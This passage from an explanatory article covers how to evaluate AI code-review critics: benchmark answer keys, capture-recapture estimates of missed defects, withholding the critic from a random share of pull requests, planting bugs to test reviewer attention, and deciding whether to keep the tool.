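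CodeReviewBench therefore also has a part with no written answer key. It collects public pull requests every day and counts a finding as correct if the developer then made a matching change. A model does the matching, and human experts agreed with 86% of its decisions. This measure is the response rate, with the weaknesses already described, but on a far larger scale, covering more than 500,000 pull requests. More than half of the reviews had no human activity after them, and the researchers left those out of the scores.

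The benchmark measures recall as the share of the developer's fixes that the critic had suggested, so it doesn't count bugs that both the developer and the critic missed. The benchmark's two parts ranked critics fairly similarly on precision, but their rankings on precision and recall combined were uncorrelated (a rank correlation of −0.05). Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and one works for Greptile, whose critic came second on precision.

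| Benchmark | A finding is correct if it matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2 | the one bug that a later fix repaired | about 33% of bugs found |
| SWE-PRBench | a problem that a human reviewer raised | 31% found |
| AACR-Bench | a human or AI comment that experts confirmed | 47% found by GPT-5.2 |
| CodeReviewBench, public pull requests | a change that the developer then made | 50% found by CodeRabbit, 76% precision for Cubic |

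*Highest results, except for AACR-Bench, where the figure is one model's recall from the diff alone.*

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the keys contain different things. The critics in CR-Bench-v2 used GPT-5.2 or smaller models, and newer critics may do considerably better. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which follows a change through several rounds of review and revision, also reports modest results, with the best model reaching an F1 slightly above 0.55.

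The ranking of critics also depends on the metric. In CodeReviewBench, ten of the fifteen critics rank in the top five under at least one way of weighing precision against recall. Scores were nearly 28 points lower on pull requests of 1,000 or more lines than on those of up to 50, so a team that merges large changes should expect a lower score than the headline figure.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

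All of these keys leave out defects that nobody has found. Comparing two separate reviews of the same change gives a rough estimate of how many there are. The method comes from biology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose a critic finds 12 real defects in a large change. A colleague who hasn't seen its list finds 10, and 6 of hers are also on the list. She found 6 of the critic's 12, or half. If she finds half of all defects, her 10 must be half of the total:

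12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 defects, which leaves about 4 that neither found.

The calculation assumes that the colleague is as likely to find a defect the critic missed as one it found. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the change contains 30 defects, and 10 of them break an aviation rule that neither reviewer knows. The reviewers can find only the other 20, so the counts are again 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate is still 20. That leaves an estimated 4 defects unfound when there are 14, and comparing the two lists would not reveal the error.

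Song's planted errors show how far off the method can be. In Song's experiment, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were on both lists. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, of which the two had found 85. That would leave 17. Song had 150 errors on record, so 65 remained. The two models' misses were only moderately correlated, yet the estimate overlooked about three quarters of what was left. (Claude's side of those data is unverified, as Song admits.)

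When the counts are this small, one doubtful match can change the estimate considerably. If the critic and the colleague had both found 5 of the same defects instead of 6, the estimated number remaining would rise from 4 to 7, and with 7 in common it would fall to about 2. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap, so someone has to remove them before calculating it.

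The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. A critic that concentrates on function and a colleague who concentrates on maintainability will share few findings even if both are thorough. For two AI critics, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason for another review, but a low one doesn't show that the review can stop.

### Withholding the critic from some changes

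Once the critic is in use, a team can find out what it adds by withholding it from a random share of pull requests:

1. When a pull request opens, software assigns it at random, with one in five going to the withheld group.
2. The critic reviews every pull request, but in the withheld group its findings go into a log that the author and reviewer can't see.
3. A label on each withheld pull request states that no AI review is available, so that nobody takes the silence for a clean result.
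4. After the reviewer approves the change, but before users get it, someone checks the log, counts which real defects the reviewer had found unaided, and has the rest fixed.

Suppose reviewers who didn't see the critic's comments caught 20 of the 50 real defects in the log, while those who saw the comments fixed 160 of the 200 real defects they were shown. The critic then raised the share of these defects that people fix from 40% to 80%. A response rate doesn't measure this increase, because people would have found some of the 160 defects without the critic.

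The log lists only what the critic found. If reviewers have begun to skim because they trust the critic, the harm is in the defects it missed. To measure this, the team has to count defects found after merge, both in changes reviewed with the critic and in changes reviewed without it. If 5% of changes normally need a later bug fix and the critic cuts this to 4%, a team needs about 6,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop to 2.5% takes about 900 in each group. Most small teams will never have enough data to detect a modest benefit, though they could notice a large one.

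Reviewers' habits can also distort the comparison. A reviewer who has the critic's help on four changes out of five may read the fifth just as hurriedly, or may take extra care because of the label. Assigning whole teams to one group or the other reduces this problem, but differences between the teams could then be mistaken for effects of the critic. The team should also keep code that handles passwords or payments out of the withheld group.

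### Checking that people still read

A planted bug can test the reviewer as well as the critic. Someone adds a defect to a live pull request, preferably of a kind the critic is known to miss, and records whether the reviewer catches it. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 such bugs on changes without the critic and 5 of 20 on changes where the critic reported nothing, they are probably taking its silence as approval. A planted false alarm would test whether reviewers accept whatever the critic reports.

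Planting bugs in live work needs more care than planting them in copies. Software has to block the merge until somebody removes the bug, and reviewers should know that bugs are sometimes planted, even if they don't know when. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, so the test could miss some complacency. Planting bugs too often also wastes the reviewers' time, which the critic is meant to save.

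Approval time is much easier to record but much harder to interpret. A shorter time can mean that the critic has already dealt with the routine problems, or that the reviewer has stopped reading. It becomes informative when the team also looks at how many planted bugs reviewers catch. If reviewers take a third less time and catch as many as before, the critic is saving them work, but if they catch fewer, they are reading less. The team should also compare changes of similar size, since AI-written pull requests may be larger.

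### Defects after merge

The most important outcome is how many defects reach users, which is hard to count because a team has to link each bug fix to the change that introduced the bug. The tracing method from CR-Bench can do this automatically, but it identifies the last edit to the faulty lines, which may only have reformatted them. It also fails when the bug is a missing line, because there is nothing to trace. A short counting period misses problems that take time to appear, such as the duplicated delivery rule. The critic can even raise the count, because developers will fix old bugs that it happens to mention.

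Companies have published claims about the results of their own critics. OpenAI claimed fewer bug fixes after merge but gave no figures. Wang and Smith (2026) give more detail in *The Verification Stack* about a critic from their company, OpenHands, which makes AI coding agents. In six months the critic published over 1,000 reviews on more than 900 pull requests in one of the company's own projects. The average time to merge fell by 58%, test coverage rose by nearly 25%, and static analysers reported simpler code and fewer possible security flaws.

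None of these figures measures defects after release. There was no comparison group, so better models or a growing use of coding agents could explain some of the change. One overall index of maintainability got worse, which Wang and Smith attribute to the project growing from 61,000 to 148,000 lines. They also count a pull request on which the critic makes no suggestions as perfect precision, so a critic that makes none on 60 pull requests out of 100, and has half of its suggestions adopted on each of the other 40, scores 80%.

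These are vendors' claims, and they don't establish that a critic reduces defects after release. In an independent study, He and colleagues looked for bug fixes after merge, but they didn't compare changes with and without a critic. A team that wants to know how a critic affects defects after release in its own code will probably have to measure it.

### Acting on the results

The team should write down what it will count as success before it sees any results, as Shen and colleagues did. Otherwise it can too easily find some number to justify a tool it has already paid for.

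| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Changes with the critic need fewer later fixes, and reviewers catch as many planted bugs as before | Keep it |
| It finds many replayed defects, but most of its other findings are false or trivial | Retune it to report less, then repeat the replay |
| Its findings are mostly right, but it misses many serious defects | Restrict it to advice, with a person approving every change |
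| Reviewers catch fewer planted bugs when the critic reports nothing | Retune it to show findings only after the reviewer's own reading, and remove it if the gap persists |
| Reviewers already find nearly everything in the withheld log, and reviews take longer with the critic | Remove it |

Based on the published results, most critics belong in the third row. Pereira and colleagues also place them there, and conclude that a critic that finds a third of known defects should assist reviewers but not decide what gets merged.

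A team that decides to keep a critic should recheck that decision when the critic changes. Between February and April 2026, CodeReviewBench detected eight abrupt shifts in the scores of six critics, and only five of those shifts matched a release the vendor had announced. The team should therefore save its planted and replayed bugs and add each serious defect that reaches users. It should rerun the whole set after every update, and about once a month in case of an unannounced update.
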